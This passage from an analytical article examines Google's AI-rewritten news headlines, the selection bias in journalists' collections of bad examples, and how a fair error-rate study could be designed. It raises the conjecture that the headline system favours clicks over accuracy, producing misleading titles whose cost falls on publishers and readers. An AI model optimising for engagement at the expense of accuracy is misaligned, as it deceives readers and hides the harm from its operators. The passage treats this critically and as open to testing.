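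heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) notes that Google hasn't made clear whether or how it measured satisfaction. The article suspects that false titles earn many clicks and frustrate many readers, and that only the clicks count for Google because readers blame the publisher. That is a conjecture about Google's motives, but the point about blame matters for any loop. Someone who feels cheated by "Steam Machine price revealed" may avoid Ars Technica, which published the article, and keep using Discover. The operator would then see the click and miss most of the cost.

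An outside researcher could test the simpler explanation, that shortening alone caused the errors, by asking a language model for four-word titles for the same articles without mentioning readers or engagement. If those titles contained about as many errors as Google's, shortening alone could be the cause. If they contained far fewer, the cause could be a preference for clicks, a weaker model or the merging of several stories.

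### What collections of bad headlines leave out

These cases come mostly from journalists who noticed that Google had changed their own or their colleagues' headlines. Their complaints show that serious errors occurred, but not how often, because acceptable headlines rarely prompt a news story. The Verge's first article on the subject, *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense*, concedes that some of the titles "seem fine", including "Origami model wins prize".

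Such a collection can mislead readers about how often AI titles are bad. Suppose, for illustration, that journalists publicise 1 in 100 bad AI titles but only 1 in 10,000 good ones. If 2 percent of a system's titles are bad, bad ones will make up about 67 percent of the published examples. If 20 percent are bad, the share will be about 96 percent. Both collections would look damning, although the second system produces bad titles ten times as often as the first.

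Repeated coverage of the same examples adds to the impression. The Steam Machine title appears in both PC Gamer's complaint and The Decoder's report, and several outlets retold the two Search examples from The Verge. The Search test also has an entry in a database of AI incidents, OECD's *Google's AI-Generated Headlines in Search Results Spark Misinformation Concerns* (2026). There is no reason for such a database to include titles that worked.

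Publishers also have a commercial interest in the dispute. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of more than 400 publishers in which Discover's share of their traffic from Google rose from 37 to roughly 68 percent. Outlets that depend on Discover have good reason to watch for errors there and to describe them as harshly as they can, so the before-and-after wording of the headlines is stronger evidence than the commentary around it.

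A journalist will notice if Google's new title reverses a story, but may miss one that drops "may" from a medical finding, a change that paraphrasing alone often causes. Publishers have no tool that shows when Google has changed a title, so they have to search for their own articles and compare the headlines. These searches can miss changes. When heise online searched from Germany on March 22, 2026, two of the affected articles appeared with their original headlines, perhaps because Google showed the new titles only in some regions or to some users.

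To estimate the real error rate, researchers would need to take a random sample of titles and have people compare each one with the articles behind it, without knowing whether a journalist or an AI wrote the title. If about 5 percent were misleading, roughly 460 titles would be enough to measure the rate to within two percentage points. The sample should include publishers' own headlines for the same stories, since human editors also exaggerate.
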